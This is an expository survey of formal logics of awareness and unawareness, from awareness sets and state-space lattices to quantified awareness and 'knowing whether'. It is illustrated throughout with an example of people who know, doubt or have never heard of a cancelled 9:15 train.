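So far, an awareness set can be any list at all. Someone could be aware of "p and q" without being aware of "q and p". Schipper suggests that this could even be useful, because people who read down a list of search results stop when they find a satisfactory one, so the order of the list affects what they become aware of. To describe someone like Dev, however, logicians usually impose two conditions:

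- Awareness is generated by atoms: an agent is aware of a formula if and only if she is aware of every atom in it.
- Agents know what they are aware of: the awareness set is the same at all worlds connected by an arrow.

The condition on atoms guarantees symmetry, because p and ¬p have the same atom. But it is a strong idealisation, because someone may be able to think about each of twenty propositions without being able to think about a complicated formula combining them all.

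If the arrows also form a partition, explicit knowledge obeys the laws of S5 within the limits of what the agent is aware of. Negative introspection becomes ¬Kφ ∧ Aφ → K¬Kφ, so an agent who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't, provided that she is aware of it. She also knows every logical truth of which she is aware. From these laws one can derive

Aφ ↔ Kφ ∨ K¬Kφ.

If an agent is aware of φ but doesn't know it, weakened negative introspection gives K¬Kφ. Conversely, knowing either φ or ¬Kφ requires being aware of the atoms in φ. So an agent is aware of φ exactly when she knows φ or knows that she doesn't know it. This two-level definition of awareness led back to S5 in the usual logics, but here it is a theorem, and agents can still be unaware of propositions.

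The theorem doesn't hold for Carla, because her arrows don't form a partition. The two-level definition still wrongly classifies her as unaware that the train is running, although she firmly believes it is. Awareness sets avoid this error because "the train is running" is on her list. A single logic with awareness sets can therefore describe Ann, Ben, Carla and Dev, as long as it doesn't require the arrows to form a partition.

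Implicit knowledge is harder to make sense of. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (Kubono and Tojo, 2025) describes a woman reading a cookbook who isn't thinking about the colour of her phone but would know it as soon as anyone asked. Implicit knowledge is easy enough to accept in her case, but less natural for someone who lacks the concepts. Schipper imagines Isaac Newton saying that he knows the theory of relativity but is unfortunately not aware of it. One could reply that implicit knowledge is what the agent *would* know if she were aware of it. But becoming aware of something changes a person's state of mind, and she might then no longer have the knowledge that the model ascribed to her.

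Dev's own model is odd in a similar way. His awareness set is the same at all accessible worlds, so he implicitly knows that he is unaware of p, and it is hard to say what this knowledge consists in. The four worlds make most sense as an outside observer's description of Dev, since he would find out about the train if anyone showed him the model.

### States in the agent's own vocabulary

Modica and Rustichini do without implicit knowledge. Their 1999 system has K as its only basic operator for knowledge and keeps their two-level definition of awareness, but it restricts a rule of inference. Under the usual rule, anyone who knows a sentence knows every provably equivalent sentence. Since q is equivalent to q ∧ (p ∨ ¬p), Dev would know a sentence about the 9:15 just by knowing that his kettle is on. In the 1999 system, the rule applies only if the two sentences contain the same atoms.

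Being unaware of something doesn't make a person worse at logic. Modica and Rustichini therefore let the agent reason as well as an agent in S5, but only about what he is aware of. They add symmetry as an axiom, together with the principle that anyone aware of a conjunction is aware of both conjuncts.

Their models contain two kinds of state. An objective state specifies whether each atom is true. A subjective state does this only for the atoms the agent is aware of. A projection maps each objective state to the subjective state that remains after deleting the atoms the agent is unaware of. For Dev, the four objective states project onto two subjective ones, "on" and "off". He considers only subjective states possible, and since he can see the kettle, he considers only "on" possible.

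To know p, Dev would need p to be true at "on", but p is neither true nor false there, so he doesn't know it. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know p, because ¬Kp contains the atom p and so is neither true nor false at "on" either. Adding more Ks and negations doesn't change this. Dev therefore has no knowledge about p at any level, and he is unaware of it by the two-level definition. He still knows q, because q is true at "on".

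Awareness can also vary from state to state, as in Modica and Rustichini's version of the Sherlock Holmes story. When the dog barks, Holmes's assistant hears it and knows that it is barking. When the dog is silent, he doesn't think of barking at all. In the earlier model of unawareness, by contrast, Watson still considered an intruder possible on the silent night. In the simplest version of Modica and Rustichini's model, the dog's barking is the only atom, so the assistant's subjective space on a silent night has a single state, which describes nothing. He can know only the trivially true sentence there. Modica and Rustichini compare this to "cogito ergo sum" in an otherwise empty mind.

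Subjective states violate the real states assumption, since "the 9:15 is cancelled or it isn't" is not true at "on". If we look only at the objective states, every sentence is true or false, but event sufficiency fails, as it does with awareness sets.

These models work for one agent but not for several. If Dev thinks about Ben, the states Ben considers possible must lie in the same subjective space as Dev's. Dev would then have to assume that Ben is aware of the kettle too.

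### A lattice of state spaces

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, which appeared in a journal in 2006, solve this problem with more state spaces. They order the spaces by expressive power, meaning by how much one can describe in them. The spaces form a lattice, so for any group of spaces there is a least expressive space above them all and a most expressive one below them all. The train and the kettle need four spaces with nine states in total:

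| Space | States | What its states describe |
|---|---|---|
| Full | cancelled and on; cancelled and off; running and on; running and off | The train and the kettle |
| Train | cancelled; running | Only the train |
| Kettle | on; off | Only the kettle |
| Empty | a single state | Neither |

Projections map each state to its less detailed versions. "Cancelled and on", for example, projects to "cancelled" in the train space and to "on" in the kettle space, and both project to the single state of the empty space.

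An event consists of some states in one space, called its base space, and every state in a more expressive space that projects to one of them. Let E be the event that the 9:15 is cancelled. Its base space is the train space, and E contains the state "cancelled" and the two states of the full space in which the train is cancelled.

The negation of an event contains the states of its base space that are *not* in the event, along with the more detailed versions of those states. The negation of E therefore contains "running" and the two states of the full space in which the train is running. The two kettle states and the empty one belong neither to E nor to its negation. Schipper (2022) explains in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness* that the ordinary complement would wrongly include states in which one can't express the event.

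Each space also has its own contradictory event. "The train is both cancelled and not cancelled" and "the kettle is both on and off" contain no states, but they count as different events because stating them requires different vocabularies.

At each state, an agent considers a set of states possible, all in one space that is at most as expressive as the actual state's space. The set must include the actual state as described in that space, and the agent must consider the same set possible at each of its members. Further conditions ensure that describing her situation in less detail doesn't change what she knows and is aware of, except for what the description can no longer express. She knows an event E at a state if all the states she considers possible there belong to E. If there is no state at which she knows E, then K(E), the event that she knows E, is the contradiction of E's base space.

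Suppose the actual state is "cancelled and on". Dev considers only "on" possible, in the kettle space. Ben, who has never heard of Dev's kettle, considers "cancelled" and "running" possible, in the train space. Let T be the event that contains the six states in which one can describe the train, two from the train space and four from the full space. The two-level definition then works as follows:

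| Event | For Dev | For Ben |
|---|---|---|
| K(E): he knows that the train is cancelled | the train contradiction | the train contradiction |
| ¬K(E): he doesn't know it | T | T |
| K¬K(E): he knows that he doesn't know it | the train contradiction | T |
| U(E) = ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E): he is unaware of it | T | the train contradiction |

Dev and Ben first differ in the third row. The two states that Ben considers possible belong to T, so he knows ¬K(E). The only state that Dev considers possible, "on", doesn't belong to T, so he doesn't know ¬K(E). Dev's result depends on how Heifetz and colleagues define negation. With the ordinary complement, ¬K(E) would contain all nine states, including "on", and Dev would know that he didn't know about the train.

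The three axioms of Dekel and colleagues all hold in the lattice, but their proof of triviality fails there. Nobody knows that she is unaware of E, so KU(E) has no states. In a standard model, the negation of KU(E) is therefore the set of all states, which every agent knows. In the lattice, the negation is only T, so the proof shows only that whoever is unaware of E doesn't know T. Dev doesn't know T, but he can still know that his kettle is on.

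Fritz and Lederman's triviality theorem, which relied on symmetry and the principle about conjunctions, does not hold in the lattice for a similar reason. Its proof uses a single contradictory event, which stays the same whatever one adds to it. In the lattice, adding "the train is cancelled" to "the kettle is both on and off" gives a different event, the contradiction of the full space.

The lattice does not satisfy real states, but it mostly satisfies event sufficiency, because q and q ∧ (p ∨ ¬p) are no longer true in the same states. At "on", for example, q is true but the longer sentence is not. Only contradictions, which are true in no state, need separate labels.

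One can also read part of the lattice from Dev's point of view. The kettle space and the empty space together form a model that doesn't include the 9:15 train, so anyone could show it to him without making him aware of the train.

### How different are the models?

Despite these differences, the models have the same logic. Schipper reports a 2008 theorem by Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo that relates awareness-set models to lattice models. If the arrows form a partition and the two usual conditions on awareness sets hold, every situation in one kind of model has a counterpart in the other that satisfies the same formulas about explicit knowledge and awareness.

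Copying all the worlds of a model with awareness sets, once for each set of atoms, turns the model into a lattice. Two atoms give four sets, so Dev's four worlds become sixteen states, some of which differ only in facts that their space can't express. Halpern had proved a similar result in 2001 for Modica and Rustichini's models. For a single agent, the economist Jing Li's 2009 model is also equivalent. It represents awareness as a set of yes-or-no questions that the agent has in mind, such as "Is the train cancelled?"

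So no evidence about what Dev knows or is aware of could show whether to give up real states or event sufficiency. Event sufficiency fails if we describe him from outside, with sentences about the train, and real states fail if we describe the possibilities as they appear to him.

In practice, the lattice suits economists, who often need to reason from each player's point of view, because it contains each player's own picture of the situation. Awareness sets are more flexible for modeling people who are aware of complicated formulas in irregular ways. The theorem doesn't cover such people, because their awareness isn't generated by atoms. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) lets the language differ from world to world, so that an agent can be unsure whether she is aware of everything.

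### Ignorance of a topic

In all these logics, oblivion is a lack of awareness. Kubyshkina and Petrolo make it a source of ignorance instead. They assign a topic to each atom, and the topic of a longer sentence combines the topics of its atoms. The agent grasps some topics and not others. Their operator for ignorance whether then has two ways of being true:

Iφ is true at w if and only if the agent does not grasp the topic of φ, or φ is true at some worlds accessible from w and false at others.

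They illustrate this with an example adapted from Stalnaker. King William III of England knew whether England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. Let p now be "England can avoid war with France" and q "England can avoid nuclear war with France". The model has two worlds, w and w′, both accessible from w. Both sentences are true at both worlds, but William grasps the topic of p but not that of q. At w he isn't ignorant whether p, since he grasps its topic and p is true at every accessible world. The sentence p ∧ (q ∨ ¬q) is equivalent to p, but he is ignorant whether it is true because its topic includes nuclear war.

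Let p be "the 9:15 is cancelled" again. By the new definition, Dev is ignorant whether p no matter where his arrows lead. This definition agrees with the original one, ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p, if K stands for explicit knowledge and grasping a topic is the same as being aware of the atoms. Someone then satisfies the original formula if she is unaware of p or if her information leaves p open.

The new operator can also express oblivion without K. Someone who grasps the topic of p is never ignorant whether "the 9:15 is cancelled or it isn't", because that sentence is true everywhere. So I(p ∨ ¬p) is true of Dev and false of Ann, Ben and Carla. This formula is needed to distinguish Dev from Carla, because counting orders of ignorance doesn't separate them. Ip has the same topic as p, so Dev is ignorant whether p, ignorant whether he is ignorant, and so on at every order, and in S4 the same is true of Carla.

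It sounds odd to call Dev ignorant of something so trivial. Kubyshkina and Petrolo answer that such a person isn't in a position to start reasoning about the sentence, but could work out that it is true if someone presented it to him.

For disbelieving ignorance, they make the opposite choice and require the agent to grasp the topic. A person must have some idea of what the claim is about to be wrongly convinced that Rome isn't the capital of Italy. Carla can therefore be disbelievingly ignorant of the cancellation, but Dev can't.

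Topics differ from awareness sets in two ways. Several atoms can share a topic, so someone who grasps "the 9:15 is cancelled" may automatically grasp "the 9:15 is late". The agent also grasps the same topics at every world of the model, so the model cannot describe someone like Holmes's assistant, who thinks of the dog only when it barks.

### Knowledge that rests on something one has never considered

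In the awareness-set model, someone explicitly knows whatever she implicitly knows and is aware of. Kubono and Tojo think that this gives people too much knowledge. In their example, two students take a geometry exam and have to say whether an angle x is 30 degrees. The last step of the proof uses three premises:

- Two sides of a triangle are equal.
- The angles opposite these sides add up to 60 degrees.
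- Angles opposite equal sides are equal.

Each of the two angles is therefore 30 degrees, and x is one of them. But to establish the second premise, a student must know that an exterior angle of a triangle equals the sum of the two interior angles not next to it. Student a has this theorem in mind but student b doesn't, so b never arrives at the claim that the angles add up to 60 degrees and is unaware of it.

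Both students have learned the theorems and can see the diagram, so the answer follows from their information, and both implicitly know it. Both are also aware of the proposition that x is 30 degrees, because the exam question mentions it. By the old definition, they both explicitly know the answer, although b can't find it.

To avoid this, Kubono and Tojo introduce a second way in which an agent can fail to distinguish two worlds. She can't tell them apart if she is aware of the same atoms in both and they differ only in atoms she is unaware of. In their definition, an agent explicitly knows φ if she is aware of φ and φ is true at every world she can reach by any chain of steps. Each step leads to a world she can't distinguish from the last one, either because of her information or because of what she is unaware of.

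The model for the exam has three worlds. The two premises b has in mind, about the equal sides and their angles, are true at all three.

| World | The two angles add up to 60 degrees | x is 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | true | true |
| v | false | true |
| u | false | false |

The students' information distinguishes w from the other two worlds but doesn't distinguish v from u. Student a is aware of everything in the table, so she can't get from w to any other world, and she explicitly knows that x is 30 degrees. Student b is unaware of the claim about the sum of the angles, which is the only difference between w and v, so she can't tell them apart. She can get from w to v and then to u, where x isn't 30 degrees. So she doesn't explicitly know that x is 30 degrees, even though she implicitly knows it and is aware of it.

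The same thing could happen to Dev if he glances at a friend's photo without noticing the departures board in the background, which shows that the 9:15 train is cancelled. Suppose his information implies that if the train is cancelled, his friend will be late. By the old definition, he would explicitly know that his friend will be late, even though he has never thought about the train. By the new one, he need not know it. In the worlds he considers, the train might be running and his friend late for some other reason, and if the train were running, his information wouldn't tell him whether his friend would be late. This gives the same chain of three worlds as in the exam.

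The new definition depends heavily on which worlds the model contains. Without v, student b could reach no world other than w, so she would know the answer after all. But v is geometrically impossible, because if the two angles are equal and one is 30 degrees, they must add up to 60. Kubono and Tojo can allow v because they treat geometrical theorems as facts that logic alone doesn't guarantee. This is reasonable for a student who doesn't have the theorem in mind, but the modeller then has to decide which impossible worlds she fails to rule out.

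The lattice can have a similar effect, because it requires that what an agent considers possible depend only on how the actual state looks in her own space. If w and v look the same to b, she must consider the same states possible at both. But a lattice may contain distinct states that agree on everything their space can describe. The translation from awareness sets produces such duplicates, so b again knows the answer after the translation.

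Even under the new definition, anyone who has all the premises in mind knows what follows from them. Kubono and Tojo set aside people who are limited in other ways, such as a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate.

### Do awareness sets explain anything?

In the awareness-set model, Dev is oblivious of the train because whoever built the model left p off his list, which may not explain much. Modica and Rustichini draw a related contrast between the awareness-set approach, where awareness is a separate operator that has the desired properties by definition, and their own, where they define awareness in terms of knowledge and *prove* that it has those properties.

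This difference is smaller than it looks. Modica and Rustichini's proofs depend on symmetry and the conjunction principle, which they assume as axioms. The modeller also has to decide which atoms each subjective space contains in their models, and make a similar decision in the lattice about where each agent's possible states lie. The models are equivalent under the usual conditions, so the modeller has to supply the same facts about awareness in each.

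The arrows in a possible-worlds model are stipulated too, and nothing in the model explains why Ben can't tell whether the train is running. The model only shows what follows if he can't, for instance that he knows he is ignorant. Awareness sets also let us derive consequences from what we stipulate. Under the two usual conditions, it follows that Dev is unaware of his own unawareness and that nobody in his position could know of it. Without such conditions the objection is much stronger, because an arbitrary list can fit almost any combination of knowledge and ignorance.

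Another reply connects awareness with behaviour. Schipper has shown how to characterise what an agent considers possible in the lattice by her preferences among actions, which choice experiments could in principle test. But an experimenter who offers Dev a bet on the 9:15 also makes him aware of it.

In *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, Lorini and Song answer the objection more directly by computing awareness from an agent's explicit beliefs. Each agent has a belief base, which is the set of formulas she explicitly believes. She implicitly believes whatever is true in all the states that fit her belief base and the agents' shared background information. She is aware of an atom if and only if it occurs somewhere in her belief base. If Dev's base contains only "the kettle is on", he is aware of the kettle and unaware of the train, and the model doesn't need a separate list of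 what he is aware of. Ben's base might contain "if the 9:15 is cancelled, I will take the bus", which makes him aware of the cancellation even if he doesn't believe that it has happened.

In this logic too, someone can be aware of a proposition and implicitly believe it without explicitly believing it. Suppose an agent's belief base contains p₁, p₂, p₁ → p₃ and (p₂ ∧ p₃) → p₄. She is aware of all four atoms, and p₄ follows from her beliefs in two steps, but she doesn't explicitly believe p₄ until she has taken them. The geometry exam is different because student b lacks a premise, so she can't reach the answer by reasoning further from what she has in mind.

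The belief base is also an assumption about the agent, but it is often easier to justify than a list of what she is aware of. If the agent is a computer program, we may be able to read its belief base from its stored data. The drawback is that an agent can't be aware of something unless at least one of her beliefs mentions it. Someone who idly imagines a 9:15 train counts as oblivious of it unless her belief base contains a sentence about it, even one as trivial as "the 9:15 is cancelled or it isn't".

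## Can someone know that there are things she has never thought of?

By KU introspection, Dev can't know that he is unaware of the 9:15 being cancelled, but he may well know that there are *some* things he has never thought of. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (Halpern and Rêgo 2006) gives the example of a family doctor who sends a patient to an oncologist. She knows that the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient and that she herself is unaware of, but she doesn't know which things they are.

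The logics of awareness described so far can't express what the doctor knows, because their formulas mention particular propositions. A disjunction such as "I am unaware of p, or of q, or of r" would have to include every atom, which is impossible if there are infinitely many, since formulas are finite. If there are finitely many, the disjunction can be written, but under the usual conditions the doctor can't know it. She is aware of a sentence only if she is aware of every atom in it, so to know the disjunction she would have to be aware of all the atoms, and then it would be false.

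### Quantifying over formulas

Halpern and Rêgo therefore add variables that stand for formulas, with the quantifiers ∀x ("for every formula x") and ∃x ("there is a formula x"). With A for awareness and K for explicit knowledge, the doctor's general knowledge of her own unawareness is

K(∃x ¬Ax).

K∃x¬Ax means that she knows there is some formula she is unaware of, whereas ∃x K¬Ax means that there is a particular formula she knows she is unaware of. Under the usual conditions the second is always false, but the first can still be true, just as someone can know that one of the trains is late without knowing which one.

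Other logics with such quantifiers let the variables range over sets of worlds. That doesn't work for awareness, since Dev can be aware of one sentence and unaware of another that is true at exactly the same worlds. Halpern and Rêgo use substitution instead, so ∀xφ is true if φ is true whichever sentence replaces x. They allow only sentences without quantifiers as replacements, because otherwise the truth of ∀x x ("every sentence is true") would depend on the truth of every sentence, including ∀x x itself.

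Their worked example is about an investor, i, and a fund broker, b. Let p now be "the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than to fall tomorrow", and let q be "Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings tomorrow". The model has one world, where p and q are both true, and each person has an arrow from that world to itself. Both people therefore implicitly know every truth, and their awareness sets determine what they know explicitly. All four sentences in the table are true.

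| Sentence | Investor knows it explicitly | Broker knows it explicitly |
|---|---|---|
| p | yes | yes |
| q | no | yes |
| A_b q ∧ ¬A_i q: the broker is aware of q and the investor isn't | no | yes |
| ∃x(A_b x ∧ ¬A_i x): the broker is aware of something the investor isn't | yes | no |

The sentence in the last row is true because q is an example of such an x. That sentence is also in the investor's awareness set, so he explicitly knows it. He doesn't explicitly know q or any other sentence containing q, because none of them is in his set.

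In the last row, the broker strangely knows that he is aware of q and that the investor isn't, but doesn't know that there is anything of this kind, because the general sentence is missing from his set. Halpern and Rêgo suggest repairing this by requiring that anyone who is aware of an instance is also aware of the general sentence. Under this condition, almost everyone can ask whether there is something she is unaware of. Dev is aware of his kettle, so he is aware of the false sentence "I am unaware of the kettle being on", and therefore of "there is something I am unaware of". The usual condition that awareness is generated by atoms has the same result, because ∃x¬Ax contains no atoms that he could be unaware of.

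### The cost of the quantifiers

A formula is valid if it is true at every world of every model. Halpern and Rêgo give a complete set of axioms for their logic, provided that there are infinitely many atoms. Validity is therefore recursively enumerable, which means that a computer can list the valid formulas so that each one eventually appears. But the search for a formula that isn't valid may go on forever, and validity is undecidable because no program can settle the question in every case.

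The proof translates first-order logic with a single two-place predicate, for which validity is known to be undecidable, into formulas about one agent's knowledge and awareness. With quantifiers but no awareness operator, validity is still undecidable if there are two or more agents, or if the arrows need not be Euclidean. It is decidable for a single agent whose arrows are Euclidean, but that logic can't describe the doctor or the investor.

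### Being unsure whether one has thought of everything

Economists usually assume that awareness is generated by atoms and that agents know what they are aware of. Under these two conditions, the 2006 logic has an unwelcome consequence. Suppose Dev is unaware of some atom. His awareness set is the same at every accessible world, and every world has the same atoms, so the atom is missing from his set at all of them. The sentence ∃x¬Ax is then true at every accessible world, and he is aware of it because it contains no atoms. So he knows it:

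∃x¬Ax → K(∃x¬Ax).

By the same reasoning, someone who is aware of everything knows that she is, and someone who is oblivious of anything knows that she is oblivious of something. Nobody could then wonder whether there is something she has never thought of. This gives people too much self-knowledge, since one doctor may be unsure whether she has overlooked something, and another may have overlooked something without ever suspecting it.

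Halpern and Rêgo solved the problem in 2009 by giving each world its own language, an idea they took from Modica and Rustichini. A formula can be true at a world only if all its atoms belong to that world's language, and quantifiers range only over sentences in that language. Dev is still aware of the same atoms at every accessible world, but the languages of some of those worlds may include atoms he is unaware of. At all three worlds in this example, he is aware only of the kettle.

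| World | Atoms in its language | Is there something Dev is unaware of? |
|---|---|---|
| w | the kettle, the train | yes |
| v | the kettle | no |
| u | the kettle, a fire drill | yes |

Suppose the actual world is w. If Dev can't rule out w or v, he doesn't know whether there is something he is unaware of. If he can rule out v but not w or u, he knows there is something he is unaware of. He doesn't know what it is, since it is the train at w and the fire drill at u.

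Dev can consider a world possible whose language mentions the train because, according to Halpern and Rêgo, atoms of this kind are only labels for concepts he doesn't understand. Swapping one label for another doesn't change what he knows, but the number of labels can matter. Suppose Dev thinks that Ann may be aware of something he isn't, and that Ben may be aware of something else that neither Dev nor Ann is aware of. Representing this requires a world with at least two labels.

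The Barcan formula, a principle of the old logic, also fails in the new one. Under this formula, if someone knows of each thing that it has a certain property, she knows that everything has it. Suppose the actual world is v and Dev can't rule out w. For each sentence in the language of v, he knows that he is aware of its atoms. But he doesn't know that he is aware of everything, because at w he isn't. Similarly, Carla couldn't tell whether her list of everything she knew was complete.

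With different languages at different worlds, separate awareness sets are no longer necessary. "The train is cancelled or it isn't" is true only at worlds whose language contains the train. So if one of the worlds Dev considers possible lacks that atom, he doesn't know the sentence even implicitly. Halpern and Rêgo add a condition that any atom an agent is unaware of is missing from at least one accessible world, as in both of the cases above where the actual world is w. With L for implicit knowledge, we then have

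Aφ ↔ L(φ ∨ ¬φ).

If the arrows form a partition, this is also equivalent to the two-level definition, Lφ ∨ L¬Lφ. The part of the logic without quantifiers then has the same axioms as the logic of Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's lattice. The revised logic therefore keeps the economists' account of awareness and adds general statements about it.

Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung independently found the same problem and also let the domain vary from world to world, but their quantifiers range over objects instead of formulas. This suits Dev's most natural wording, "There are trains I have never heard of", because it is about trains, not sentences.

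### A smaller language that a computer can decide

The examples of the doctor and the investor don't need unlimited quantification. Ågotnes and Alechina (2014), in *A Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge of Unawareness*, replace the quantifiers with two kinds of statement:

- C_a: a is aware of everything.
- R_ab: b is aware of everything that a is aware of.

C_a replaces ∀xA_a x, and R_ab replaces ∀x(A_a x → A_b x). If d is the doctor, K_d ¬C_d means that she knows there is something she is unaware of. If i is the investor and b is the broker, K_i ¬R_bi means that the investor knows the broker is aware of something the investor is not.

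Each world again has its own set of atoms, so an agent can be unsure whether she is aware of everything. But in this logic the set limits what agents can be aware of, not what is true. Ågotnes and Alechina argue that a statement about the structure of the hydrogen atom was already true in the Middle Ages, although nobody could have been aware of it.

Their logic is decidable. A formula is satisfiable if it is true at some world of some model, and valid if its negation isn't satisfiable, so a test for satisfiability also settles validity. Ågotnes and Alechina prove that the satisfiability problem is PSPACE-complete. A program can solve it using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, and the problem is at least as hard as any other that can be solved within such a limit. Ordinary epistemic logic with several agents is in the same class, so by this measure the new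 statements add no difficulty.

| | Halpern and Rêgo, 2006 | Halpern and Rêgo, 2009 | Ågotnes and Alechina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone know that she is unaware of something? | yes | yes | yes |
| Can she be unsure whether she is, under the two usual conditions? | no | yes | yes |
| Can the logic express "he knows something I am unaware of"? | yes | yes | no |
| Is validity decidable? | no | no result as of 2014 | yes |

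The third row goes back to the computer scientist Yoram Moses, who pointed out that the smaller language cannot express a slightly changed version of the investor example. Suppose the investor knows that the broker *knows* something that he himself is unaware of. With quantifiers, one can write this as K_i ∃x(K_b x ∧ ¬A_i x), but C and R compare only what people are aware of.

The difference matters to someone choosing an adviser. In an example from Schipper, a client is unaware of both p and q. One expert is aware only of q but always knows whether it is true. Another is aware of both p and q but doesn't know whether either is true. If we compare only awareness, the second expert is better, since he is aware of everything the first is and more. But the first knows something the second doesn't, and that is the reason to hire her. The client can know all this about the experts without being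 aware of p or q, but the logic of C and R can't express that reason.

### How it can change a choice

Schipper's example comes from a version of the lattice that adds quantifiers. At each state, the quantifiers range over a "domain of discourse", which may include events that one can't describe at that state. He compares this to a German hearing an Inuit use a word for a kind of soft, deep snow. The German can tell that the sentence is about something, but not what. KU introspection still holds in these models, yet someone can know that there might be something she is unaware of.

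This knowledge can affect what she does. In Schipper's simplest example, a client consults an expert only if she knows that the expert is aware of something she isn't. The model has two fully described states, one where q is true and one where it is false. In both, the expert is aware of q and the client is not. But only where q is true does she know that there might be something of this kind, so she consults the expert there and not in the other state. Her unawareness of q is the same in both, so it can't explain the difference. (Tying her suspicion to the truth of q is a convenience of the small model, since she can hardly be responding to q itself.)

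The man whose planned driveway breaks city regulations could benefit in the same way. If he suspects that there are obstacles he hasn't thought of, he may ask an architect before he builds, without having any idea that the driveway is the problem.

People often only suspect, more or less strongly, that there are things they have never thought of. In *Awareness of unawareness*, Karni and Vierø (2017) therefore model how likely a person thinks she is to discover consequences she can't yet imagine. They derive these beliefs from her choices and assign a utility to the unknown consequences, even though there may be none. In *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, Walker and Dietz (2011) characterise "ignorance aversion", an aversion to uncertainty from factors one is unaware of. An ignorance-averse person might take a familiar route to an interview instead of a new one,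 even if the new one looks just as safe on every risk she can list.

Schipper objects that Karni and Vierø, like Ågotnes and Alechina, essentially use a "catch all" for everything a person hasn't thought of. This limits what they can express about several people. For example, a client may know that there is something that both experts are aware of and she isn't. With R, one can say that each expert is aware of something the client isn't, but not that it is the same thing.

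## What can one agent know about another's knowledge, ignorance or oblivion?

Let p again stand for "the 9:15 is cancelled". Ann knows that p because she has read the departures board. She has seen Ben walk past the board without looking, and she has overheard Carla, who was holding an old timetable, telling someone that the train is running. She also knows that her friend Dev has never heard of the train. To express what Ann knows about the others, we need formulas that combine operators for different people, such as K_a I_b p, which means "Ann knows that Ben is ignorant whether p".

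If Ann knows that Ben knows that p, then she knows that p too, because people know only truths and she can work this out. In symbols, K_a K_b p implies K_a p. But Ann can know that Ben knows *whether* p without knowing whether p herself. For example, she may know that Ben has read the departure board, and therefore that he knows whether the train is cancelled. If she doesn't know whether it is, it makes sense for her to ask him.

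| Whom it is about | What Ann can know | Can that person know it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | I_b p: he is ignorant whether the train is cancelled | yes |
| Ben | p ∧ ¬K_b p: it is cancelled and he doesn't know it | no |
| Carla | I_c p ∧ ¬K_c I_c p: she is ignorant and doesn't know that she is | no |
| Dev | U_d p: he is unaware of the cancellation | no |

In the model with two worlds, w (cancelled) and v (running), Carla is ignorant at w without knowing it, because she can't rule out v. Ann can rule out v, which leaves her only w, so she knows this about Carla:

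K_a(I_c p ∧ ¬K_c I_c p).

The earlier proofs of unknowability don't apply to Ann. Fitch's argument leads to a contradiction only if the person who knows is also the one who is ignorant. Fine's proof relied on a world where the ignorant person isn't ignorant and that she can't rule out, but Ann can rule it out. When Ann thinks "Dev is unaware of the 9:15", she has the train in mind, but this doesn't make Dev think of it.

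Carla can't even know that Ann knows she is in this state, because Carla would then know it herself. But Carla can know that Ann knows *whether* she is in this state, since Ann knows this in both of the worlds that Carla can't rule out.

Someone can also learn about the train from what another person knows or doesn't know. In the model, Carla is ignorant only if the train is cancelled, so a stranger who knows about her timetable, and then learns only that she is ignorant, can infer that it is cancelled. The stranger could infer nothing about the train from Ben's ignorance, because Ben would be ignorant whether or not it was cancelled.

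### "Knows that" and "knows whether"

With one person who satisfies S5, there are only four possible states of knowledge about whether a train is cancelled. The train is cancelled or it isn't, and she knows whether it is or she doesn't. Further levels of knowledge about her own knowledge add no states, because she always knows whether she knows. In *"Knowing Whether," "Knowing That," and The Cardinality of State Spaces*, Hart, Heifetz and Samet (1996) asked how many states there are with two people who both satisfy S5.

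It looks easy to produce endlessly many states. Start with p, and at each step add either that the other person knows the last statement or that they don't. Each step doubles the number of lists. The trouble is that some of the lists are contradictory. The shortest of these has five statements:

1. p
2. K_a p
3. ¬K_b K_a p
4. ¬K_a ¬K_b K_a p
5. K_b ¬K_a ¬K_b K_a p

Hart and colleagues illustrate this with a phone call from Godot, but the train example also works. Ann reads that the 9:15 is cancelled and leaves Ben a voicemail to tell him. He hasn't listened to it, so he doesn't know that she knows. Ann can't tell whether he has listened, so she doesn't know that he doesn't know. The first four statements are now true.

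Suppose that someone Ben trusts then tells him the fourth statement. He can reason as follows. If Ann didn't know of the cancellation, she would know that she didn't. She would then know that nobody could know that she knew of it, so she would be certain that Ben didn't. But according to the fourth statement she isn't certain of this, so she must know of the cancellation. Ben now knows that Ann knows, so the third statement is now false.

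The reasoning depends on negative introspection, because it assumes that Ann would know of her own ignorance. If she could be ignorant without knowing it, all five statements could be true together.

Hart and colleagues add that the next contradictory list that doesn't contain this one has nine statements. They left open whether there are as many consistent lists as real numbers.

They avoid the problem by using a different operator, J, for "knows whether":

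J_a p = K_a p ∨ K_a ¬p.

Ann knows whether p (J_a p) exactly when she is not ignorant whether p (¬I_a p). One can also define K from J, because Ann knows p exactly when p is true and she knows whether p. But chains of K behave very differently from chains of J. K_b K_a p implies both K_a p and p, so a higher-level statement can conflict with a lower-level one. J_b J_a p means only that Ben knows whether Ann knows whether p, and it leaves open whether she does.

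One can therefore describe a state by answering a series of yes-or-no questions:

| Level | Question about Ann | Question about Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is the train cancelled? | (the same question) |
| 1 | Does she know whether the train is cancelled? | Does he know whether the train is cancelled? |
| 2 | Does she know the answer to Ben's level-1 question? | Does he know the answer to Ann's level-1 question? |
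| 3 | Does she know the answer to Ben's level-2 question? | Does he know the answer to Ann's level-2 question? |

There are two possible answers at level 0, eight combinations up to level 1, and 32 up to level 2. Suppose that the train is cancelled, Ann knows whether it is, and Ben doesn't. This leaves four combinations at level 2, and each of them could easily occur at a station:

| Does Ann know whether Ben knows? | Does Ben know whether Ann knows? | How it could happen |
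|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Ben has forgotten his glasses and asks Ann to read the board for him; she has read it but not yet answered |
| yes | no | Ann has read the board and sees Ben walk past it without looking; he doesn't notice her |
| no | yes | Ben sees Ann reading the board from too far away to read it himself; she doesn't notice him |
| no | no | Ann has read the board and Ben hasn't, and neither has seen the other |

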